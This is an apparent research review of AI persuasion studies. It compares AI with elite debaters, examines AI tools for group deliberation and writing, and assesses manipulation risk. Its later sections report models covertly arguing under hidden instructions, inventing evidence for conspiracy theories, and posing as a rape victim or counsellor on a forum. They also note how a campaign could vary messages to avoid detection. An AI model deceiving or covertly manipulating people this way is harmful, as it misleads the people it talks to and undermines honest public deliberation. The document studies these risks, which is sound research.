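The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI average.

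Then 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers also made the AI work at a debater's pace. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. The constrained version waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned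 fell by the same amount. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell about half as much.

The average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation (R²) in persuasion between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

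The experiment can't isolate the effect of claims, because the constraint changed length, speed and number of claims together. The coached debaters' results also don't fit the claim-density account very well. They made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which means they went from about three to about four and a half. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as they did but was only as persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive on average, or the number of claims is partly a proxy for something else.

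When 2,782 people rated the same issues again five to ten months later, AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If persuasion depends on newness to the listener, repeating the same arguments should do little to restore the effect, unless the listener has forgotten them. Switching to a different company's model might not help much either, since models tend to make the same arguments.

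Information also seems to affect opinions more than actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people's sense of having learned something predicted how far their attitudes changed (a correlation of 0.85) but not whether they acted. The information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign a petition. Models can still prompt action with certain facts. In the fourth experiment of 2026, a model that described what a donation would achieve raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

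### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims go with more persuasion, and say that their data can't distinguish them.

One possibility is that each claim adds the same small amount to the effect. Whether a claim is new to the listener then matters if people have already taken familiar claims into account. A person who has long known that traffic is noisy has no reason to move towards a car ban on hearing it again. If a listener already knows a share *q* of the persuader's *n* claims, only *n*(1 − *q*) can have an effect. In that case, twice as many new claims should have twice the effect, but the constrained AI, with a third of the claims, kept about 70 percent of the effect. So later claims must add less than earlier ones, perhaps because many of them support a point the listener has already accepted.

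Another explanation is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular person is most receptive to. If each claim has a probability *p* of being that argument, the chance that a list of *n* claims includes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 percent, a list of 12 claims includes it 72 percent of the time, and a list of 37 claims 98 percent of the time. The ratio between these percentages is close to the one in the experiment, though a different *p* would give a different ratio. Newness to the listener matters most in this explanation, because an argument that suits someone so well would probably have changed their mind already if they had heard it.

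The remaining possibility is that people take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A reader who receives 300 words within a second can't check every fact, and may conclude that anyone with so much evidence is probably right. In that case, 37 familiar claims would persuade as well as 37 new ones. People did seem unable to judge the claims individually, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

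The study's best evidence that newness to the listener matters is that AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue. It was 7.0 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of knowledge and 5.4 points for those three-quarters of the way up. Less informed people would find more of the claims new, but they may also hold their opinions less firmly or rely more on the number of claims, so the difference doesn't rule out the other explanations. The drop in listeners' sense of having learned something also suggests that newness matters, but false claims were as closely linked to that feeling as true ones.

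*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides evidence that the choice of claims may matter more than their number. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most then discussed it with a model that argued against it. With its usual instructions, the model lowered their belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment. When it had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling it to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut its claims from about 26 to 18, and belief fell by 13.8 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six points or more, so it doesn't show that brevity helped, but there was no sign that making fewer claims made the model less persuasive.

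The same study also includes a rough test of whether arguments persuade more when they are new to the listener. In the second experiment, participants said whether they had heard many arguments against their belief and whether they had discussed it with people who disagreed. Those who had were about as likely to be persuaded as those who hadn't, which is some evidence against persuasive arguments theory. But someone can hear many arguments against a belief without hearing the ones the model used, so Costello and colleagues suggest that future studies measure familiarity with those arguments.

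None of these studies measured whether an argument was new, and claim density doesn't measure this even indirectly. It counts factual claims, which usually serve as premises. The researchers checked these claims by searching the web, so any that passed had probably already been published. A model could score highly by adding ten published statistics about forged permits to the stock argument that bans create black markets, while a model that stated a new principle without citing any facts would score zero.

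### Listeners who don't argue back

An argument can also succeed because the listener doesn't resist it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's initial position. People who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

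Tomaino's explanation is that people see a chatbot's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. People who believed they were talking to AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own side.

The effect of the AI label shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The label also lost its advantage when people received a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino takes this as evidence that the advantage comes from how people behave in conversation.

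This can't easily explain AI's lead over the debaters, because nobody told those listeners whom they were talking to, although some may have guessed. But long, rapid messages might have a similar effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that they may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. They would have expected opinions formed this way to fade faster, but AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

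AI's persuasive advantage might also come from its style. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that a model's messages were longer, more complex and more certain in tone than those of people paid to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, however, adjusting for expressions of certainty and doubt did not reduce AI's lead. The 2025 study also found that the model, unlike the human persuaders, became less persuasive over successive questions, perhaps because people got used to its style, as they can to an argument.

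People may also resist an argument less when it is new to them. They often have a reply ready for an argument they have heard before, as debaters do with prepared rebuttals, but have to invent a reply to an unfamiliar one on the spot.

### How to test newness separately

To find out how much it matters that an argument is new to the listener, researchers would have to hold the number of claims fixed and vary how many the listener already knows. They could collect 24 arguments of similar length for a proposal such as the Berlin car ban, each built on one accurate claim. A week before the conversation, each participant would read a random 12 of them. In the conversation, the model would present 12 arguments to each participant. Some participants would have already read all 12, some none, and the rest half.

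Each argument would then be familiar to some people and new to others, so differences in quality between arguments would even out. The researchers would measure opinions again just before the conversation, in case the reading had already changed them. They would tell everyone that their partner was an AI, to keep the effect Tomaino describes the same in every group. They would also count how often people argued back.

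If people respond only to the number of claims, all three groups should change their minds equally. If each new argument adds the same amount, the group that hears six new ones should move half as far as the group that hears 12. If one suitable argument is enough to persuade someone, and each new argument has a 10 percent chance of suiting them, six would persuade 47 percent of people and 12 would persuade 72 percent, so the group that hears six would move about two-thirds as far.

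The comparison between the constrained AI and the coached debaters used about 2,500 conversations, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.4 points. Since 12 claims from the constrained AI moved opinions by nearly 10 points, the comparison can show whether newness to the listener matters much. Distinguishing half of that effect from two-thirds of it would take several times as many conversations.

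A second experiment could vary whether an argument has been made before. The model would use only arguments that none of the participants had heard. Half would be common in a large reference corpus. For the other half, a thorough search and a panel of specialists would have found no precedent. People who had heard none of the arguments would first rate them, so that the researchers could match the two sets for validity.

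Persuasive arguments theory predicts no difference between the two sets, because these listeners can't tell a common argument they have missed from one that nobody has made. A new argument should be more persuasive than a common one only to people who have heard nearly all the others. To test for that advantage, the researchers would need a separate group of traffic planners, and would have to include common arguments that the planners already know.

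## Effects on AI-assisted deliberation

People who deliberate are trying to reach a good decision together, rather than just change each other's minds, so they need to hear the relevant arguments, including those that only one or two of them would raise. These don't have to be arguments that nobody has made before. An assembly on the Berlin car ban would make a worse decision if nobody mentioned the decades-old principle that no one has a right to keep a street open to cars, or if the one member who can reach a dialysis clinic only by car said nothing.

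*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that language models could bring deliberation to far more people. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together a cross-section of the public to work through an issue, typically have 50 to 200 members. Open consultations reach more people, but most participants state their views without engaging with anyone else's. A model can read thousands of contributions cheaply. But it may drop unusual ones, since minority views are often scarce both in the text models learn from and in the summaries they write.

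### Drafting a common position

The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach understanding through communication. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

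1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the drafts that the group will see.
5. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system writes a revised set.

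The voting rule is the Schulze method, under which a statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others in turn. Suppose two Berliners prefer the full ban to a trial without fines, and the trial to no change. Two others rank the options in reverse, and a fifth prefers the trial, then the ban. The trial beats each alternative by three to two, although only one person put it first. The rule favors statements that most people can accept. Including a reason that only one member holds might raise a statement's rank with that person but lower its rank with the other four.

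In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups also disagreed less afterwards, unlike groups that held discussions without a mediator. The system's statements presented the majority's position better than the human mediators' did, and included the minority's about as well. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted each side in proportion to its size, while the revised ones gave the minority more weight than its size alone would give it.

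These tests measured whether a statement reflected the minority's position, but not whether it included their reasons. A statement could give opponents of the car ban their due weight and still leave out the dialysis patient's point. The patient can raise the point again in the round of criticism. People whose views were missing have the most to criticise, which may be why the revised statements favoured the minority.

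*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects more broadly that the evidence consists mainly of people's rankings of statements. High rankings show that participants found the text acceptable, but not that they took in one another's perspectives. The paper suggests a test based on the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe also argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a system named after him that searches for consensus may work against his theory.

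Participants in such systems still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This seems to put rare arguments at risk, because a representative that knows only a person's position has to find the reasons itself. When Kim and colleagues gave models a writer's main argument and biography, the models' reasons came no closer to human ones. *The Deliberative Deficit* warns that simulated deliberation tends to drift towards the model's own baseline views.

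### Mapping and summarizing opinions

On the platform Pol.is, participants post short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements unite or divide the groups. Tessler and colleagues point out that it works from the votes and makes little use of the reasoning in the statements. But a rare argument at least stays on the platform in its author's own words.

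Another approach is to select a few statements that represent people's views in proportion to how many hold them. Fish and colleagues worked out formal guarantees for this in 2025. Roughly, if 100 people are represented by five statements, any 20 who agree with one another could claim one. This protects sizeable minorities but not an argument that only one person knows.

Public bodies often want a written summary instead. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. The researchers collected 300 written opinions on each of ten questions from people in the United States, and 4,500 other people rated summaries of them. The researchers used these ratings to train a small program that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion. The program's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared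 with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model.

For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each. To identify minority views, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used software to flag opinions whose content was unusual for their side or topic. Both kinds scored lower than the rest. On tariffs, the gap was up to 0.08 for self-described minorities and averaged 0.03 for unusual opinions. On how AI changes people's lives, the gaps were about 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores. For opinions picked at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

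The self-described minority opinions and the ones the software flagged overlapped by less than 10 percent. Many of the self-described ones were ordinary but hesitant. The software flagged the argument that tariffs help to restart public conversations about race, whose author did not consider it a minority view. Opinions like that one are closest to the rare arguments that deliberation needs. A gap of 0.03 to 0.04 is fairly small, but the score covers an opinion as a whole and doesn't measure whether its distinctive reason survived. Summary quality also stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions.

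### Suggesting considerations to a group

A model can also add arguments to a discussion as it happens. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five discussed whether to use AI in healthcare. The researchers had first compiled a list of arguments from 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model checked which listed arguments the group had not yet raised, and the bot introduced one of them at random with the words "Have you considered".

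In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 without it. In the second, they raised 17.4 when the researchers presented the bot as a moderator, 16.6 when they labelled it an AI moderator, and 15.4 without it. The bot had no reliable effect as an ordinary participant in the second experiment. People with the bot reported encountering more new arguments, but in the second experiment most of the groups with the bot rated the discussion as less representative.

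Experts supplied the arguments, and the model only identified which ones were missing. The experiments therefore don't show that a model could supply the missing arguments from its own knowledge, since models produce common arguments first. The researchers also counted only arguments on their list, so they would not have noticed if the bot's suggestions displaced a point that no expert had thought of.

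In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool that transcribed a 19-member student assembly's discussion of campus sustainability and used a model to simulate comments from absent stakeholders. Participants found that it raised perspectives they had not considered, but some comments were too general, a weakness also found in essays written by models. For example, a simulated bus driver might mention working conditions but not which junction blocks the buses, which a real driver could point out.

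More arguments do not guarantee a better decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups with an AI facilitator shared more information, partly because the facilitator drew in quiet members, but the groups were no more likely to choose the best option.

### Advisers who argue opposing sides

An adviser that argues for one conclusion can leave out whatever weakens its case. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second adviser, arguing the opposite side, would correct for this. They recruited both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, who judged factual claims on these subjects after exchanges with either one AI adviser or two opposing ones.

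Judges who heard both sides were 4 to 10 percent more accurate than those with a single adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Debate raised accuracy on the COVID-19 claims by up to 15.2 percent for judges with mainstream beliefs. It also raised accuracy by 4.7 percent for sceptics whose initial judgments were wrong.

These claims had correct answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. For the Berlin ban, they could measure only whether people had heard the main arguments on both sides. If the format requires one adviser to defend the ban and the other to oppose it, neither has a reason to propose a trial without fines. If both run on the same model, they will probably also overlook the same rare arguments.

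### Writing with AI help

Many people will use a model to write down what they think before any discussion starts. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, compare the trade-off in their story experiment to a social dilemma. Each writer, especially a less creative one, has a reason to use the model's ideas, even though this makes the group's stories more alike.

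In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college. GPT-5-mini rewrote every essay under three different prompts, and GPT-5 scored the results. Average quality rose from 2.69 to between 4.23 and 4.74 on a six-point scale. The essays also became much more alike in how well their parts connected, with variance (a measure of spread) falling by 68 to 78 percent.

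The effect on depth of reasoning depended on the prompt. Depth varied 47 percent less between students when the prompt was simply to improve the essay, and 89 percent more when it was to strengthen the argument structure and add counterarguments. Essays also differed more in how many viewpoints they included, but this doesn't show that the viewpoints themselves differed, because all of one essay's viewpoints could also appear in another. The students never worked with the model, so the study shows only what happens when people hand over a finished draft.

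In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 247 people who each had about five minutes to write an argumentative essay and another five to write a creative one. Some had no help, some received live comments of at most 50 words from one assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and some received them from both, each with a different role. For argumentative essays, one assistant focused on counterarguments and persuasiveness and the other on logic and evidence.

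Help from one assistant raised quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and help from two by 0.23. The researchers extracted the main points of each essay and compared them by embedding similarity. Average similarity was 0.735 without help, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant but small, and the difference between one and two assistants could be due to chance. Short comments seem to narrow people's ideas only slightly.

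The effect looks larger when the model writes the text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher than in the group without access. People who used it only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote essays much like those of the group without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, though, so heavy users may have cared less about the question from the start. Compared with the group without access, heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

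Suggestions can also steer people who go on writing for themselves. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 sessions in which an assistant with a fixed opinion about social media offered to complete people's sentences. The suggestions appeared when writers paused, typically for two seconds, and often before they had worked out an idea. Writers felt in full control, but they judged and developed the suggested idea instead of searching for their own. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

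*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which writers' attitudes shifted towards those of a biased assistant. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. It also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and it was larger than the effect of reading a list of arguments for the same side.

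### When a chatbot helps a group and when it narrows one

A chatbot can help each member of a group and still leave the group with fewer arguments. Suppose there are 20 distinct arguments about the Berlin ban, each participant knows two at random, and a chatbot gives everyone the same ten. That is half of the arguments, about the same share of human main arguments that a typical model recovers when people ask it for variety. On average, one of a participant's two arguments is already among the chatbot's ten, so consulting it takes the participant from two arguments to 11.

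For a group of *n* people, the chance that nobody knows a given argument is 0.9ⁿ, so without the chatbot the group brings 20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) arguments on average. The table compares this with what happens if everyone adds the chatbot's arguments to their own, or uses only the chatbot's.

| Group size | No chatbot | Everyone adds | Everyone replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 10 |
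| 50 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 10 |

A group of three gains however its members use the chatbot. A group of ten gains only if its members keep more than about 35 percent of their own arguments, and a group of 50 loses unless its members keep about 87 percent. Large assemblies could therefore lose the most, though they are also where summaries and chatbots save the most work.

Some arguments are better known than others, which makes the chatbot less useful to a group. Suppose the chatbot lists the ten common arguments, and each participant has an 18 percent chance of knowing any one of these but only a 2 percent chance of knowing any one of the other ten. Ten people would then have an average of 10.5 different arguments without the chatbot and 11.8 if they added its list. Fifty people would have about 16 either way, and would lose about six rare ones if they used the chatbot's list instead of their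 own arguments.

The writing studies suggest that people mostly add a model's ideas to their own when it comments on their work, and replace their own ideas with the model's when it writes the text. Replacement also distorts a discussion in a way that counting arguments doesn't reveal. Enríquez and colleagues note that people tend to treat related sources as independent and so become overconfident. If ten members of a group all repeated one chatbot's argument, they would appear to have reached it separately.

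### Remedies that researchers have tried

One precaution is to ask people for their ideas before showing them a model's. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote down an idea and then refined it with a model. The refined ideas were less varied when the model rewrote them or made suggestions, but not when it asked questions. Asking people first therefore preserves the variety of their ideas only if organisers keep the original versions or the model only asks questions.

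People can also choose the problem themselves before asking a model for solutions. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), this division of work produced the most varied product ideas of any strategy that used AI, though people working alone produced even more varied ideas. Separate chat sessions that each produced one idea gave much less variety, which may be a problem for an assembly whose members each consult a chatbot at home. An agent that repeatedly made ideas bolder also reduced variety.

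Giving writers different sources of help is promising, but the evidence is limited. When participants used Kumar and colleagues' pair of assistants, their ideas were about as varied as without AI, although some found two assistants distracting. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with ideas from varied AI personas and found no significant increase in similarity between stories. It compared only 97 stories, against 293 in the original, but the estimates tended towards less similarity.

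Organisers could combine these methods. Assembly members would first write down their arguments privately. A model would merge duplicates but keep every argument that only one person made, with a link to the original wording. It would then check the list against arguments from experts and from people the decision affects, and ask the group about the gaps. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence. A fair test would count how many of the members' original arguments were still under discussion at the end.

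## Effects on the risk of manipulation

Someone who wants an assembly to reach a particular decision could use the same tools that help its members find missing arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion from manipulation. A persuader gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while a manipulator avoids this scrutiny by deceiving them. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the difference shows up in hindsight, when a manipulated person feels "played" and can't make sense of their own motives.

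A person or model whose only goal is to change an opinion will probably use both argument and manipulation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, deliberately counts deception as a form of persuasion.

The definitions of persuasion and manipulation don't depend on whether an argument is new. If a Berliner asks a chatbot for the case against the car ban and it answers that shops might lose customers, that is persuasion. It would be manipulation if the chatbot slipped the same argument into advice about a shopping trip because a retailers' association had paid for it. Newness matters only if it makes manipulation easier, which depends on the method. A manipulator could use a large number of familiar arguments, invented evidence, true facts picked to mislead one listener, or an argument that nobody is ready to answer.

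### Many familiar arguments at once

The best evidence that the volume of arguments persuades people is that AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and length. These arguments don't have to be ones no one has made before, though volume may work better if some are new to the listener. It is debatable whether this counts as manipulation, because listeners can in principle inspect each reason, but not as fast as a chatbot supplies them.

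Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to persuade people covertly, and so could not present a large volume of arguments. First, 3,160 registered voters in the United States spent four weeks getting familiar with a general-purpose chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used the ordinary version. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

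The eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

This is partly because 40 percent of the covert group never encountered the topic, but the estimated effect on those who did was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The median covert conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open group, which fits the idea that the amount of text matters. People in the covert group were also busy with something else while reading.

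Hidden persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

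### Invented evidence

A statistic that a model makes up is usually new to the listener and absent from earlier sources, but only because it is false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well such evidence persuades. Across them, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

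The researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards in the first experiment and the standard version in the second, and allowed both to invent evidence. In the third, they instead told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they tested four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker with web access rated the models' claims, and the last column of the table gives the share it rated false when the model argued for the theory.

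| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The truth had no consistent advantage in average belief, but large shifts toward it were more common. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it.

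One participant began 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o gave the participant fabricated evidence, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99 percent sure. After a second conversation, in which the model rebutted the false claims, the participant was 10 percent sure.

Corrections also worked on average. In the first experiment, belief fell 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were nearly ideal, because the correction came right after the deception and the correcting model had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions. People who hear a false claim from a chatbot at home will rarely get a correction that is as prompt or as well informed.

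The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one roughly unchanged. In about 15 percent of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, often because it started presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the remaining conversations, its effect was 64 percent of the standard model's. Much of its persuasive power therefore did not depend on being allowed to make things up.

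GPT-5.2 behaved much the same way without the instruction. When the prompt told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 percent. Belief fell by an average of 14 points, and only 3.6 percent of the model's claims were false. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but the other three models in the fourth experiment mostly complied.

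Costello and colleagues also asked participants how much information the AI had given them that they "had not heard before", which studies rarely measure. In the first experiment, the average rating was 6.15 out of 10 when the model argued for the theory and 5.14 when it argued against it, yet the two versions changed belief by about the same amount. More new information therefore did not bring a clearly larger effect, although the comparison is rough because one version supported a suspicion and the other challenged it. More false claims did not bring a clearly larger effect either. Gemini made the highest share of false claims but moved people towards the theories less than Claude, which made half as many, although three models are too few to show a trend.

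Invented evidence seems to become less persuasive when listeners can find out that it was false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46 percent of the time if the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35 percent of the time if it was a paid human, but the model's influence weakened over the quiz. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects a similar effect across society, with people trusting models less if the models make up facts. However, participants in the first conspiracy experiment trusted AI more afterwards, and the increase was larger among those the model had misled. They had no way to discover the deception until the researchers told them.

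Personal stories are even harder to check. Linch describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich, in which GPT-4o wrote replies on ChangeMyView under several anonymous accounts. In some replies, it posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The accounts changed minds at a rate at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors had rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The invented identities may explain part of the difference, but the Zurich experiment also counted changed minds, while the OpenAI test collected quality ratings.

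### True facts chosen for one listener

A model can mislead people without saying anything false by leaving out whatever would weaken its case. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, models arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief in them, by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 5.1 in the third. Checking each claim in such a conversation would reveal few problems.

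This method needs nothing new to the record and can use facts the listener already knows, but it depends on the listener not knowing the facts left out. For example, a chatbot could tell a Berlin shopkeeper that traffic in a street near the shop fell after a trial closure but leave out that the number of customers stayed the same.

In experiments, choosing facts to suit an individual seems to make messages only slightly more persuasive. The British study of 19 models found only a small gain, and Velez and colleagues describe the known effects of political microtargeting as modest. They also mention an exception, a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues in which messages about basic income shifted opinions whether or not the researchers targeted them, but messages about an immigration policy clearly shifted opinions only when targeted.

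People's own chatbots may know far more about them than the models in these experiments did, including which arguments they have already heard. Velez and colleagues came closer to this situation than most researchers. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, and trust in the new platform rose during the first month. The hidden instructions still had only a small effect. But they didn't ask the model to match its arguments to each person's knowledge, so nobody yet knows how much that would add.

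### Arguments without a ready reply

A listener may have no reply to an argument because they have never heard it before. If there is no record of anyone making it, journalists, opponents and fact-checkers will have no reply ready either. That would give a manipulator a head start, because no one could look up the answer.

This danger is inferred from the fact that debaters rely on prepared replies and would have none for a wholly new argument. Neither the studies by Costello and colleagues and by Velez and colleagues nor the experiments with debaters compared arguments that had a published rebuttal with arguments that had none. Chatbots add to the concern. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to AI, which makes them less likely to work out a reply of their own.

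Research on inoculation suggests that preparation need not be as specific as this implies. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire had people read weak attacks on beliefs that almost everyone shared, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal, together with refutations of those attacks. They then resisted stronger attacks better than people who had not prepared. In a 1961 experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, the protection also extended to arguments that the preparation had not covered. McGuire proposed that a mild threat leads people to build up their own defences. The attacks were unfamiliar to the participants but not especially original, so the result is stronger evidence of protection against arguments new to the listener than against arguments that no one has made.

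General warnings should be even less sensitive to whether an argument is new, since they concern the speaker. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Orchinik and Rand in which a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people against political persuasion by AI. They also cite a study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, which found that models persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased.

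Defenders can also write new rebuttals quickly. DebunkBot, a chatbot by Costello and others that argues against conspiracy theories, also worked against theories about recent events such as the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. A model can find a flaw in an argument it has not seen before, so people can get a rebuttal to a new argument once they notice it and ask for one.

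Privacy may protect a manipulator more than originality does. If an argument appears in a newspaper, opponents can read it and respond the same day. If a chatbot makes it in thousands of separate conversations, each person has to answer it alone, even if the argument is old.

### Whether repetition helps defenders

Manipulation is easier to counter when a model keeps returning to the same arguments. Suppose a campaign against the Berlin proposal posts 1,000 messages, divided evenly among five arguments. Five good rebuttals answer all 1,000 messages. If the messages are divided evenly among 100 arguments, five rebuttals answer only 50 of them.

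A public rebuttal also reaches more than one person. In an interview in To Vima, Rand says his group has built versions of DebunkBot for the social network Bluesky, where users can tag a post for checking and others reading the comments may see the bot's reply.

Repetition could also expose a coordinated campaign. If the campaign draws on five arguments, any two of its messages share an argument about 20 percent of the time. If it draws on 100, they share one about 1 percent of the time. An investigator could compare these rates with the overlap among residents known to write independently.

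However, a campaign can ask its model for variety, as Kim and colleagues did with their diversified prompt. An operator who asked for too much variety would produce messages with suspiciously little overlap, but could correct this by matching how often real people repeat one another.

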